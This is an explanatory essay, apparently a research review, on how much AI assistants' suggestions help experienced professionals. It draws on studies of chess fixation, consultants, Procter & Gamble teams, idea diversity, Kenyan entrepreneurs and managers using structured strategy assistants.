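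All six grandmasters found the shorter mate. So did three of the six international masters and two of the eleven masters, but none of the eleven candidate masters found it, though they were still far stronger than the average tournament player. When the researchers moved one piece so that the familiar smothered mate no longer worked, every player who had missed the shorter mate found it. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar solution had lowered these players' performance to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker.

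All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then searched for a shorter win, but those who failed gave up after about eight or nine seconds. Candidate masters needed two minutes on average to find the shorter mate when it was the only solution. The players who missed it had no warning, because the familiar solution also won the game. Twelve other experts who were shown both solutions guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

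A suggestion would have helped these players a great deal, because anyone of their strength could check a three-move mate in seconds. People can often recognise a good answer that they would struggle to find. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a puzzle that asks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people think of "sky" quickly, but almost everyone agrees it is right once they hear it. So a suggestion can help an expert who already has a good option, if she has missed a better one and can verify it quickly. In strategy she often can't verify it quickly, and a plausible new idea may be worse than the familiar one.

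The grandmasters' success supports the argument that top experts need less help, but this evidence comes from six people and one position. Experienced professionals in most offices are probably closer to the candidate masters than to the grandmasters.

Suggestions may cause fixation as well as reduce it. Kahneman and Klein describe anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. People give a much higher estimate of the average price of a German car if they are first asked whether it is more or less than $100,000 than if the question mentions $30,000. An assistant's idea may similarly influence an expert who reads it before forming her own view.

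Objections may be more useful to experienced people than further options. Kahneman and Klein recommend Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously. Members spend two minutes writing down why, and then everyone shares their reasons. The method draws on what experienced people know while reducing their confidence in the plan. An AI assistant could also suggest reasons, and the team would only need to check whether each applied to its plan.

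### When the assistant gets better

The claim that further options are seldom better than an expert's own also weakens as AI models improve. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, on real projects that clients paid freelancers to do. It measures how often people judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%.

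These projects are finished pieces of work that meet a client's brief. Strategic advice has to suit a company that the model may know only from what the user has typed, so the rise in the score doesn't show that a model's strategic ideas now match an experienced director's. Experiments that compare models' ideas with professionals' are better evidence on that point.

It does mean that an expert's opinion of these tools can go out of date within a year. Someone who tried an assistant in 2025 and found its ideas worse than her own may have been right to stop reading them. But in the illustration, if the assistant's average suggestion improves from 60 to 70, her net loss of 1.1 points becomes a net gain of 4.6, and she won't find out unless she occasionally reads its suggestions.

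## Idea generation by novices and professionals

When people brainstorm with an AI assistant, they choose an idea from its list to develop. An experienced person should gain little from this if her own first idea usually beats everything on the list. Researchers have tested this on staff at several large companies. In most of these experiments, the participants who were less skilled or knew the task least gained more. But skilled participants usually gained too, and professionals with about a decade at their company did clearly better work with an assistant than without one.

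### Consultants and a new shoe

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. About half of them worked on a product innovation problem of a kind that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, handled well. Each consultant first invented a drink and planned its launch without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. The main task was to invent a shoe for a market or sport that existing shoes serve badly. Its 18 parts began with a list of at least ten ideas and went on to market analysis, a press release and a memo to staff. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

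Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also had the training averaged 5.9. The consultants with GPT-4 also finished more of the 18 parts and worked about a quarter faster.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues then split the consultants who had GPT-4 by their scores on the drink task. On the shoe task, the lower half scored 43% higher than they had on the drink task, and the upper half 17% higher. These figures, which people often cite as proof of levelling, probably exaggerate it because they compare each consultant with their own earlier score, not with similar consultants who had no AI. Regression to the mean will therefore have raised the lower half's figure and reduced the upper half's.

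Two other numbers in the 2026 *Organization Science* version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* add to the doubt. Among all consultants who did the shoe task, those who scored one point higher on the drink task scored only 0.17 points higher on the shoe task, on average. GPT-4 may have weakened that link for the two-thirds who had it, so the number can't show how much of the narrowing would have happened without it. Scores were also slightly more spread out among consultants with GPT-4 than among those without it, with standard deviations of 0.52 to 0.61 against 0.45. If GPT-4 had strongly levelled the group, their scores should have been closer together.

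The evidence that strong consultants gained is firmer. GPT-4 raised the average score by 1.3 points, nearly three times the standard deviation of the unaided scores. A randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 outscored a randomly chosen one without it more than 90% of the time. With an average gain that large, the better half very likely improved too.

However, even the better-performing consultants were early in their careers, and just over half of all participants had been at the firm for a year or less. The researchers warn that more senior managers might get different results.

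GPT-4 improved the consultants' ideas less than it improved their work as a whole. Design students with experience in footwear rated each shoe idea for creativity alone, and consultants with GPT-4 scored only 12% to 14% higher. But when three of the same students graded all 18 parts of the work, they found an improvement of 36% to 39%, which was more than the business students had found. Much of GPT-4's contribution may therefore have come from the planning and writing around an idea, which a good consultant can do but which takes time.

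The other half of the consultants had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The researchers designed this problem to be beyond GPT-4 by making the spreadsheet look complete while the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84% of the consultants got it right, compared with 71% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and training. The training seems to have made things worse, although the difference between the two AI groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). Graders who didn't know the right answer found the recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

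On the brand problem, consultants with a year or less at the firm were 12 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Tenure made no clear difference to quality on the shoe task.

Both tasks used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models are much stronger, and the researchers expect that any given task could become one that a new model can do. The size of these gains and losses is therefore a poor guide to how much an assistant would help or hurt a consultant today. The polish of the wrong answers is a more lasting worry, because better models also write more convincingly.

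### Planning an article and writing it

The consultants all had the same job, but *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared people whose jobs were more or less closely related to the task. The researchers worked with IG Group, a British online trading company whose web analysts regularly write articles for its website. The 2024 experiment included 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists, according to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026). Marketers know what a good web article should achieve but don't usually write one. The technologists' work had nothing to do with marketing or writing.

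Everyone first planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some people IG's own AI tool. IG executives rated the results from 1 to 5, and Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these averages:

| | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
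| Planning with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Writing with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.42 |

In planning, AI raised the scores of both groups of outsiders, the marketers and the technologists, by more than a point and those of the web analysts by 0.3. With AI, the three groups scored within 0.13 points of one another, and all three beat the web analysts who worked without it. In writing, the marketers with AI came close to the web analysts, but the technologists gained almost nothing, averaging 3.38 without AI and 3.42 with it.

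One explanation is that almost anyone can judge whether an outline covers a topic. An article requires hundreds of small choices about tone and emphasis, and a person who doesn't know what the article is for will get many of them wrong. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), by two researchers connected with the experiment, describes how technologists treated the drafts like technical documentation. They cut the sales language, shortened articles below the length that search engines favour, and deleted the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist admitted that he "added random stuff" to make his article sound more like marketing.

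According to Harvard Business Review, however, many technologists just pasted in what the tool suggested. Some people may have pasted while others edited badly. But if the drafts were about as good as the marketers' finished articles, pasting them should have earned the technologists a score near 3.9. Harmful editing fits the scores better, unless the technologists' prompts produced worse drafts.

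Only 12 web analysts took part, and some worked without AI, so each of their averages covers perhaps six people. With so few, a gap of 0.04 between them and the marketers can't show that the two groups write equally well. The published summaries don't give the analysts' unaided score, so it is also hard to tell how much the tool improved their writing. They may have benefited mostly by saving time. Rand reports that, across all participants, planning took 23 minutes with AI instead of 63, and writing took 22 minutes instead of 87.

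The researchers grouped people by occupation rather than years of work, so the experiment is evidence about domain expertise but can't determine whether experience matters.

### Experienced staff at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a larger test of experienced people, run by several of the researchers behind the consulting study. Between May and July 2024, professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing a new idea for their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The analysis covers 791 of them, who had been at the company for ten to twelve years on average. They worked on real problems that their units wanted to solve, and the best proposals would go to the heads of those units.

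The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 assistant. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, because Procter & Gamble normally starts new products that way. Everyone with the assistant had an hour of training. Judges with backgrounds in business and technology rated the proposals without knowing how people had produced them.

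| Who worked on the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations moves an average person past about 64% of those who worked alone without AI. That is modest compared with the consultants' gain, but these participants were much more experienced and worked on problems they knew. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that open-ended suggestions are of little use to anyone with long experience.

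If a colleague and an AI assistant each added a separate benefit, a pair with AI should have scored about 0.62 above a person working alone without AI, but it scored 0.39 above. That was about 0.15 better than a pair without AI, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The assistant seems to have provided some of the same benefit as a colleague. Without it, people from research and development tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, while people with it produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. An experienced person who already has a good colleague from the other side of the business may therefore gain less from a chatbot than one who works alone.

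The researchers also distinguished people whose jobs regularly involve new products from people in the same units who seldom work on them. According to BABL AI's *AI Teammates Could Reshape the Future of Work*, a secondary account of the results, the second group benefited most, and with the assistant their ideas were as good as those of experienced teams. Many of them would have known the company's razors or nappies very well but had little practice at inventing new ones, so they were not beginners in the ordinary sense.

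The same thing can happen within one person. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), a study of researchers who work across two fields, four in five participants were highly confident in their main field, but only about a quarter were in their second. One participant found little new in what AI told her about operations management, her main field, but said it was teaching her labour economics. The study relies on what participants said about the help and not on the quality of their work, but its evidence fits the pattern at Procter & Gamble.

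The assistant improved people's ideas, but the researchers found little sign that it helped people choose better among them. Experienced judgement may therefore still matter even when a model generates the ideas.

### Better ideas that resemble one another

People worked with a model in these company experiments, but Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared a model's ideas directly with people's. They asked GPT-4 for new products that college students might buy for less than $50. The human ideas came from students in a product design course, and included a high-heeled shoe whose heel folds away for walking. Potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

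GPT-4's ideas were better on average than the students' and seven times as likely to rank among the best tenth. To check whether the model was merely better at describing its ideas, the researchers had AI rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, but customers liked the rewritten versions no more than the originals. Customers also judged GPT-4's ideas only slightly less novel than the students'. The study shows that AI can beat people who are learning product design, but it didn't compare GPT-4 with people who have done it for years.

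GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students'. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how much the ideas differed in meaning, and did the same with data from three earlier studies of AI and creativity. The AI ideas were less diverse every time, though the difference ranged from small to very large.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar conflict among people who wrote short stories with ideas from a language model. A review, *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), cites the paper as evidence that creative gains are largest for people with low baseline creativity or little domain expertise. It offers two reasons: such people have more room to improve, and the tool fits badly with experts' settled routines. The review adds that expertise may also help people judge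 and adapt the model's output, which would increase experts' gains.

### Why similar ideas cost a group more

A writer who asks a chatbot for a story idea loses nothing if a stranger gets a similar one, unless they compete for the same readers. A company that collects ideas from fifty employees will develop only the best few and can easily discard the rest. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that its success therefore depends on its best idea and hardly at all on its average one. Raising the average can improve the best idea, but so can more ideas or a wider spread in their quality. If all fifty employees bring versions of the same idea, the company has in effect collected far fewer than fifty.

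A small calculation shows how this can turn a gain for each person into a loss for the group. If each of N people brings one idea, and the scores follow a bell curve, then:

Expected score of the best idea = μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(N)

Here μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and m(N) is how many standard deviations the best of N unrelated ideas is above the average, which is 0.56 for two ideas and 1.54 for ten. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the ideas succeed or fail together. It is 0 for unrelated ideas and 1 for ideas of equal quality.

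Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores of unaided ideas average 60 points and are uncorrelated, while the scores of ideas from people who all used the same assistant average 65 but have a correlation of 0.75. The standard deviation is 10 in both cases.

| People in the group | Best idea without AI | Best idea with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| 5 | 71.6 | 70.8 |
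| 10 | 75.4 | 72.7 |
| 50 | 82.5 | 76.2 |

Each person gains 5 points from the assistant. A pair still gains, but a group of five does slightly worse than it would without the assistant, and a group of fifty loses more than 6 points. For a group of ten to break even, the assistant would have to raise the average by about 7.7 points.

No study has measured the correlation in this form, so the point at which the loss begins in practice is unknown. A model whose ideas are seven times as likely to be among the best can make up for a good deal of similarity. The calculation also assumes that everyone relies on the assistant equally. If most of a team asks the same chatbot, a person who draws on her own experience adds more variety to the team's ideas than another chatbot user would, even if her idea is no better than theirs. Experienced people are the most likely to have such ideas, which gives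 managers a reason to collect them before handing out the tool, even if each of those people would have done better work with AI.

Similarity among suggestions also matters to the experienced person herself, because in the model of what suggestions are worth, only an unusually good suggestion improves on her own plan.

Much of the lost variety can be recovered. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models produce more diverse ideas than older ones, though still less diverse than people's. Variety came almost up to the human level when they pooled ideas from different companies' models, had the model reason step by step before answering, or gave it randomly chosen personas or design constraints. The model also covered steadily more of the range of possible ideas as they went from 100 ideas to 1,000, but it still had trouble reaching some areas that people had explored. Generating more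 ideas also means that someone has to read more of them.

### A tool that helped experienced designers

Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built FlexMind, an assistant that gives people objections to their ideas as well as more ideas. When a user describes a problem, such as how to clean laundry with less water, FlexMind shows 50 ideas in ten categories. If she picks a lemon spray that removes odours, she can ask for its drawbacks, and the tool lists three, including that the spray leaves dirt behind. She can then ask how to overcome that drawback, and it might suggest ionising the mist so that the dirt clumps together and sticks to a strip. Each answer becomes a card on a branching diagram, to which she can add her own ideas and objections.

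Twenty professionals in design or engineering, each with at least a year's experience, used FlexMind for half an hour on one problem and ChatGPT for half an hour on another. Both tools ran on the same model. Four specialists rated the ideas from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had produced them. Ideas from FlexMind averaged 3.18, compared with 2.59 for ideas from ChatGPT, and 17 of the 20 professionals did better with FlexMind.

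People mostly asked ChatGPT for more ideas. They asked about the drawbacks of an idea only once every two sessions with ChatGPT, compared with more than five times a session with FlexMind. Nearly half the lines of thought in ChatGPT sessions stopped at the first idea, compared with 13% in FlexMind sessions.

Yang and colleagues suggest that people had better ideas because they developed each one further. Their analysis supports this only weakly. Each extra step in developing an idea was associated with a rating 0.59 points higher in the ChatGPT sessions, but only about 0.16 points higher in the FlexMind sessions. FlexMind also showed people more than three times as many solutions as ChatGPT did (about 63 against 18), which alone could have led to some better ideas. The experiment shows that a structured tool helped these professionals more than a chatbot did, but it can't show how much either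 tool improved on what they would have done alone, because everyone used AI.

None of the 20 had worked on the two problems before. The six people in a follow-up study had more relevant knowledge, with between four and more than ten years' practice in fields such as robotics and sensing, and they brought unsolved problems from their own work. They used FlexMind for an hour and then rated its features out of 5. They gave the lowest mark, 3.5, to the opening page of 50 ideas, and 4.7 to the analysis of drawbacks. The 20 less senior professionals had given the opening page 4.2. With only six raters the difference may be chance, but it would be expected if experienced people find a list of ideas less useful than a good objection.

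One of the six, a specialist in sensors, wanted self-driving cars to share their sensor data. He knew how to collect the data but little about networks, and he got stuck trying to judge whether cars could send it directly to each other. FlexMind objected that the connections would keep breaking because cars change speed and distance so quickly. He hadn't thought of this, but he understood it at once and concluded that the idea could work if he tested its reliability. He could judge the objection because it lay just outside his specialty, much as IG's marketers could judge articles although they had never learned to write them.

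Another designer admitted that she was too excited about her idea to look for its flaws, and that seeing a possible remedy beside each one made them easier to face. A third was comparing two ways to recognise hand gestures during a talk. Seeing their drawbacks side by side showed him that one needed bulky equipment and the other would respond too slowly.

The experts did find some of the new ideas valuable. One, who wanted to teach sailors to recognise other ships' lights at night, got the idea of keeping score, as in a game, from the tool's description of a virtual-reality trainer. The expert then thought of ways to use scoring without virtual reality, including a phone that imitates the roll of a ship. Another said the tool had led him to things he would never have searched for because he hadn't known they existed. Like the chess players who missed a shorter checkmate, experienced designers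 can be stuck on a familiar approach but recognise a better one when they see it.

These six people volunteered, used the tool while its makers watched, and had no other tool to compare it with. Their accounts are good evidence of how an assistant can help an expert, but only weak evidence of how often it does.

### Students, professionals and years of work

Yang and colleagues write that researchers have tested most AI tools for generating ideas only on students or relative novices, though they give no count. Students are easier to recruit, but their results may not carry over to professionals. For example, *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) found signs that AI helped weaker architecture students in early design but did not help the more experienced ones. The paper treats this pattern as preliminary because the judges whose ratings divided the students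 into groups often disagreed. Even a solid result would apply only to students at two skill levels, none of whom had practised as architects for a decade.

Most studies of professionals using design tools are small. *Personagram* (2026) tested a tool on 12 product designers with 2 to 25 years of experience and excluded students. *FocusGen* (2026) tested one on 16 creative professionals who averaged nearly eight years of experience. Everyone in that study used their usual AI tool first and the new one second, so practice could explain some of any improvement. Groups this small can't show whether the more experienced participants gained less.

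The larger experiments have enough people, but they divide them in other ways:

| Study | Participants | How the researchers separated them |
|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants, mostly early in their careers | Score on a task without AI |
| Vendraminelli and colleagues | 78 employees | Distance of their job from the task |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | 791 professionals with 10 to 12 years at the company on average | How often their job involves new products |

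These studies group people by baseline performance or domain expertise, not by years of experience. A direct test would give the same brainstorming assistant to people with two years and people with twenty years in the same job, and compare each group with equally experienced colleagues who worked without it. The Procter & Gamble experiment came closest, since its participants' length of service varied widely, but it used years at the company mainly to adjust its estimates. Its main comparison was between people who often develop new products and people who seldom do.

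## Choosing among suggestions in strategy and business decisions

In most of the brainstorming experiments, judges graded ideas on paper. Business owners also have to put an idea into practice, and a bad one costs them money. If an adviser offers several suggestions of mixed quality, the result depends largely on which ones the owner acts on. The same list can therefore widen the gap in performance between two owners.

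The table shows how, using invented numbers. An adviser gives two shopkeepers the same three suggestions, and each carries out one. The first tends to choose badly and the second well.

| Suggestion | Effect on profit | Chance that the first shopkeeper picks it | Chance that the second picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut prices | −20% | 50% | 10% |
| Start a loyalty card | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Stock a product that regulars keep asking for | +20% | 20% | 60% |

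On average, the first shopkeeper's profit falls by 6% and the second's rises by 10%. The mean effect across the two is a 2% gain, which a researcher could easily miss in noisy data. Choosing among suggestions matters much less when nearly all of them are at least adequate, as was roughly the case for the support agents.

### A business adviser on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested an AI adviser on 640 small-business owners in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, *Management Science*). They recruited the owners in 2023 through an advertisement on Meta's platforms that did not mention AI, to avoid attracting mainly people keen on the technology. The owners were 26 years old on average, and about half had finished college. Most sold food or clothes or farmed, and some ran internet cafés.

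The researchers randomly gave 322 of them a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions on WhatsApp. It was instructed to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with little money, to offer three to five practical strategies at a time, and to avoid costly ones. Owners could type a suggestion's number to learn more about it. The researchers warned them that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to use. The other 318 owners got links to free business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Earlier research suggested that sending such guides has no effect on a business.

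All the owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month, three times before the experiment and four times after it began. The researchers combined these figures into one index and split the owners at the median of their scores from before the experiment.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit (p = 0.32). But owners who started in the lower half did nearly 10% worse than similar owners without it, while those who started in the upper half may have done over 15% better. The two effects differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

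The evidence for the loss among weak owners is stronger than the evidence for the gain among strong owners. The loss remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several effects at once (p = 0.02), and so did the difference between the groups. The gain narrowly missed the usual significance threshold even before the correction (p = 0.07). Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, reports the gain without this caveat, and so does the published overview of *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), the researchers' article for managers.

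The control group rules out regression to the mean as an explanation for the split, and a change of scale would not remove the split, because one group did worse. However, the owners reported the revenue and profit figures themselves, and the figures cover only about two and a half months. A new product or customers won by a discount might take longer than that to pay off.

These results concern baseline performance, not experience. Only 16% of the owners had a business at least three years old, so hardly any of the strong performers were veterans. The researchers found no clear difference in gains between frequent ChatGPT users and other owners (p = 0.52). Practice with AI tools evidently didn't protect owners from bad advice, or not by enough for the experiment to detect.

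### The same advice, acted on differently

The conversation records contain little evidence that the strong owners asked better questions or received better answers. Among those who used the assistant, the typical weak owner sent nine messages and the typical strong owner eight, and both received about 15 pieces of advice. The researchers had GPT-4 sort 1,450 business questions and their answers by topic, and the mix was much the same for both groups. Community engagement, market research and loyalty programmes were among the most common suggestions.

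Topics are a coarse measure of advice, since good and bad advice on marketing both count as marketing. But the assistant's only information about an owner was what that owner typed, and the two groups' messages were similar in length and subject, so it had little basis for advising one group better than the other.

Weak and strong owners were also about equally likely to say they had changed something in their business. They did act on the advice, since a word in the assistant's answers was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in the owner's later account of what had changed, even after the researchers controlled for the words in the owner's questions.

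The two groups differed in what they changed. Among weak owners without the assistant, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Among strong owners, access had no clear effect on the share, and the estimate was slightly negative.

A small shop can lose a lot from a modest discount. Suppose it buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. A 10% discount cuts the profit on each sale from 20 shillings to 10, so the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. If its customers would have bought the item anyway, the discount halves the shop's profit on it.

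Strong owners also turn to discounts and advertising, though. Without the assistant, 55% of them mentioned these changes, about the same share as weak owners who had it. On this measure, the assistant made weak owners behave more like successful ones, and they still did worse. Copying worked for the support agents because customers with the same fault need much the same reply, but a discount that suits a busy shop with a healthy margin may hurt a quiet one. Otis and colleagues did not measure the size of the discounts, and they can't show that these changes caused the losses.

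The strong owners' changes were more specific. Those with the assistant used about a fifth more uncommon words, such as "detergent", "headphones" and "peanut", than strong owners without it, while weak owners used no more than before. One strong owner, who ran an internet café, used the assistant to find another source of electricity during power cuts and opened a small salon next door. A poultry farmer bought chicks that the assistant had recommended and could then sell them for 250 to 300 shillings each instead of 150. A third owner began to repair phones and televisions. Weak owners typically lowered prices, posted on social media or offered free delivery, and one painted the shop.

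Otis and colleagues chose these accounts as the most typical of how owners with the assistant differed from owners without it, so the accounts show the contrast at its sharpest. Some strong owners also gave discounts, including the poultry farmer, who cut some prices slightly to keep up with competitors.

### A milk seller and a fast-food owner

Two conversations that the researchers published almost in full show what choosing among suggestions involves. One is with a milk seller from the weaker half. After a supplier raised its price, the seller raised the retail price to match and lost some customers. The seller picked flexible pricing from the assistant's first list, and the assistant then proposed bulk discounts, loyalty points, offers such as buy one, get one free, and selling milk in smaller measures. Several of these would have further cut a margin that the supplier's price increase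 had just reduced.

The seller then asked what else to sell, and chose other dairy products. Later the seller reported that they had not found a reliable supplier and that customers did not like the new products, which included cheese and yoghurt. When the seller asked again what to add, the assistant's first suggestion was to make cheese.

The other conversation is with an owner from the stronger half, who runs a fast-food place beside a minibus terminus. The assistant's suggestions included a more distinctive menu, a loyalty programme and community events. The owner replied that unusual dishes would cost more to prepare, that most customers had low or middle incomes, and that community events would cost money. The assistant then proposed cheaper versions of each idea. Later the owner tried a new special meal, which sold fairly well, and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The assistant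 advised adding one dish at a time and asking customers what they thought. The owner pointed out that many customers were passengers passing through, whose opinions might be a poor guide to everyday trade.

The fast-food owner supplied facts that no general adviser could have known, and used them to reject or reshape the advice. Six of the milk seller's ten messages were just the number of an option on the assistant's list, compared with two of the fast-food owner's fourteen. The gap was much smaller across the whole sample, where weak owners sent 5.4 such replies on average and strong owners 4.6, so many strong owners must also have picked options from the assistant's lists and chosen well.

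Otis and colleagues conclude that the groups differed in their ability to select and carry out advice from a list of mixed quality. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access". Their conclusion is the most natural reading of the evidence, but they inferred the owners' judgement from past revenue and profit, which also depend on location, savings and luck. A low-performing owner might know that a repair service would earn more than a discount but lack the tools, skill or money to start one, whereas any owner can cut prices the same day.

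The researchers also looked for changes in seven other areas, including management practices, time management and how often owners tried new products, but found no consistent pattern. The best available explanation is therefore the content of the changes.

### A structured assistant for managers

If people differ in how well they choose, an assistant that guides their reasoning might help them more than one that only answers questions. *Beyond Black Boxes*, published in *Strategy Science* in 2026, describes a test of this idea with a system called Aristotle. The full system has ten specialised AI assistants that take a manager from defining a problem to comparing and testing possible strategies. The researchers tested a smaller version with three assistants. One reads each message, decides whether the user wants a new plan or an explanation, and passes the message to one of the other two.

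In December 2024 the researchers recruited managers in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They excluded 373 people, mostly for failing checks on attention and consistency, which left 976. The managers all watched a three-minute video on how to set out the causes that would make a business succeed. They then had to plan a profitable technology start-up that would halve food waste in restaurants within five years. Each manager wrote a first version alone and estimated its chance of success.

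For the revision, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with ordinary GPT-4o chat, or with the three-part version of Aristotle. The two AI tools looked the same on screen and ran on the same model. Two experts in strategy and entrepreneurship then rated every plan from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used AI.

The table shows how much more each group improved between its first and second versions than similar people who worked without AI. Asterisks mark results that are significant at the usual threshold.

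| Group | Measure | GPT-4o chat | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 managers | Experts' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.26* | −0.03 |
| All 976 managers | Own estimate of success (percentage points) | +1.7 | +3.3* |
| 184 with at least ten years as a manager | Experts' rating of quality | +0.20 | +0.42* |
| 184 with at least ten years as a manager | Own estimate of success | +0.8 | +4.0 |
| 113 with a doctorate | Experts' rating of quality | +0.55 | +0.16 |
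| 113 with a doctorate | Own estimate of success | +4.7* | +8.4* |

Ordinary chat improved the plans slightly on average. Aristotle, the structured system, made people more optimistic about their plans but did not improve them on average. The researchers conclude that a structured system suits experienced managers, whose plans improved with it, but misleads people with doctorates, who became more optimistic without producing better work. They call this a problem of fit between the user, the system and the task.

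Unlike the Kenyan study, this one sorts people by time spent in a role. The effect of ordinary chat on the 184 long-serving managers may be the most relevant figure for the claim that experienced people have little use for suggestions. Their gain of 0.20 was not significant, while the gain for the whole sample was, but 184 people split across three conditions leaves only about 60 in each. If the result for all 976 people is roughly the average of the two groups, weighted by size, then managers with less than ten years' experience gained about 0.27 from chat. Gains of 0.20 and 0.27 are practically the same in samples of this size, so the experiment is not evidence that chat helped the experienced managers less.

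### Whether the groups really differ

The researchers report results for each subgroup but don't test the difference between them. Their figures allow a rough test. By the same reasoning as before, managers with less than ten years' experience did about 0.14 points worse with Aristotle than without any AI, while the experienced group did 0.42 better. That gap of 0.56 is nearly two and a half times its standard error, a measure of how far it could be off by chance. The gap would be unlikely to be due to chance if this were the only comparison in the study.

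It was one of many comparisons, however. The researchers examined two subgroups on eight outcomes for two tools, and a few such comparisons will look significant by chance. The experienced managers' gain only just met the usual threshold (p = 0.046) and would not remain significant after the kind of correction Otis and colleagues applied. The researchers call the experiment exploratory.

The evidence that Aristotle suited the experienced managers better than ordinary chat is also weak, because the gap between 0.42 and 0.20 is only about as large as its standard error. A firm that chose the structured system for its senior staff because of this result would be relying on a difference that could easily disappear in a second experiment.

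The findings on people with doctorates are weaker still, because each condition had fewer than 40 of them. The effect of Aristotle on the quality of their plans could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.3 and +0.6. That range includes a bigger improvement than the experienced managers achieved, so the experiment doesn't show that Aristotle failed to help people with doctorates. Ordinary chat seems to have helped them a good deal. It raised the experts' estimate of their plans' chance of success by a statistically significant 16 percentage points, but the gain in rated quality was not significant (p = 0.10).

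The ratings are also somewhat uncertain, because two people scored all 1,952 plans and a third rater with different tastes could have shifted averages of this size. The researchers had two language models rate every plan as well. At the start of the experiment, the models' scores correlated with the experts' (0.74) but seldom matched them exactly. By the models' scores, experienced managers still improved with Aristotle, but only by 0.11 points.

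The participants had four years of managerial experience on average, but few are likely to have known much about waste in restaurant kitchens. They had no money in the venture and no colleagues to persuade, and they could submit the revision after two minutes. The researchers deliberately chose a simple task and an online sample, reasoning that a tool that helped even there would be worth developing. A positive result is therefore encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what a director would do with the same tool over three months.

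### How each group used the tools

What managers learn from an assistant depends on whether they ask it to criticise their plan or write one. To see which they did, the researchers used language models to classify 1,273 messages from 603 participants by what the sender wanted. Participants sent about two messages each, and the 39% who sent only one were more likely to hand over the whole task than to ask for an evaluation or a refinement. Overall, participants handed over the task in 32% of first messages and 19% of third messages.

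According to the researchers, people with doctorates used Aristotle more like an autopilot. About 34% of their messages delegated the task, against a comparison figure of 22%, and 64% of these users asked only one question, compared with 34% of the people with doctorates who had ordinary chat. Experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to check or improve their work, doing so in 36% of messages against a comparison figure of 26%.

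The figures support this explanation less well than they seem to, although it would account for both results with one habit. People with doctorates also asked Aristotle to check or improve their work in 36% of their messages, the same share as the experienced managers. The researchers describe that share as low for one group, which they compare with 41%, and high for the other, which they compare with 26%. People also chose how to use the tool, so those who asked for criticism may have been more careful to begin with and might have improved their plans anyway.

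Asking the AI only one question is still a plausible warning sign, because a user who accepts one fluent answer and moves on has had no chance to find out what is wrong with it.

### Confidence that the work has not earned

A strategist who becomes more certain of a plan that hasn't improved may be worse off, because she will spend more on it and look less hard for its flaws. Managers in the Aristotle experiment estimated an average 63% chance of building a profitable start-up that halved restaurant food waste before any of them had AI. Those who then revised their plans alone raised their estimate by 5 points, and those who used either of the two AI tools raised theirs by more.

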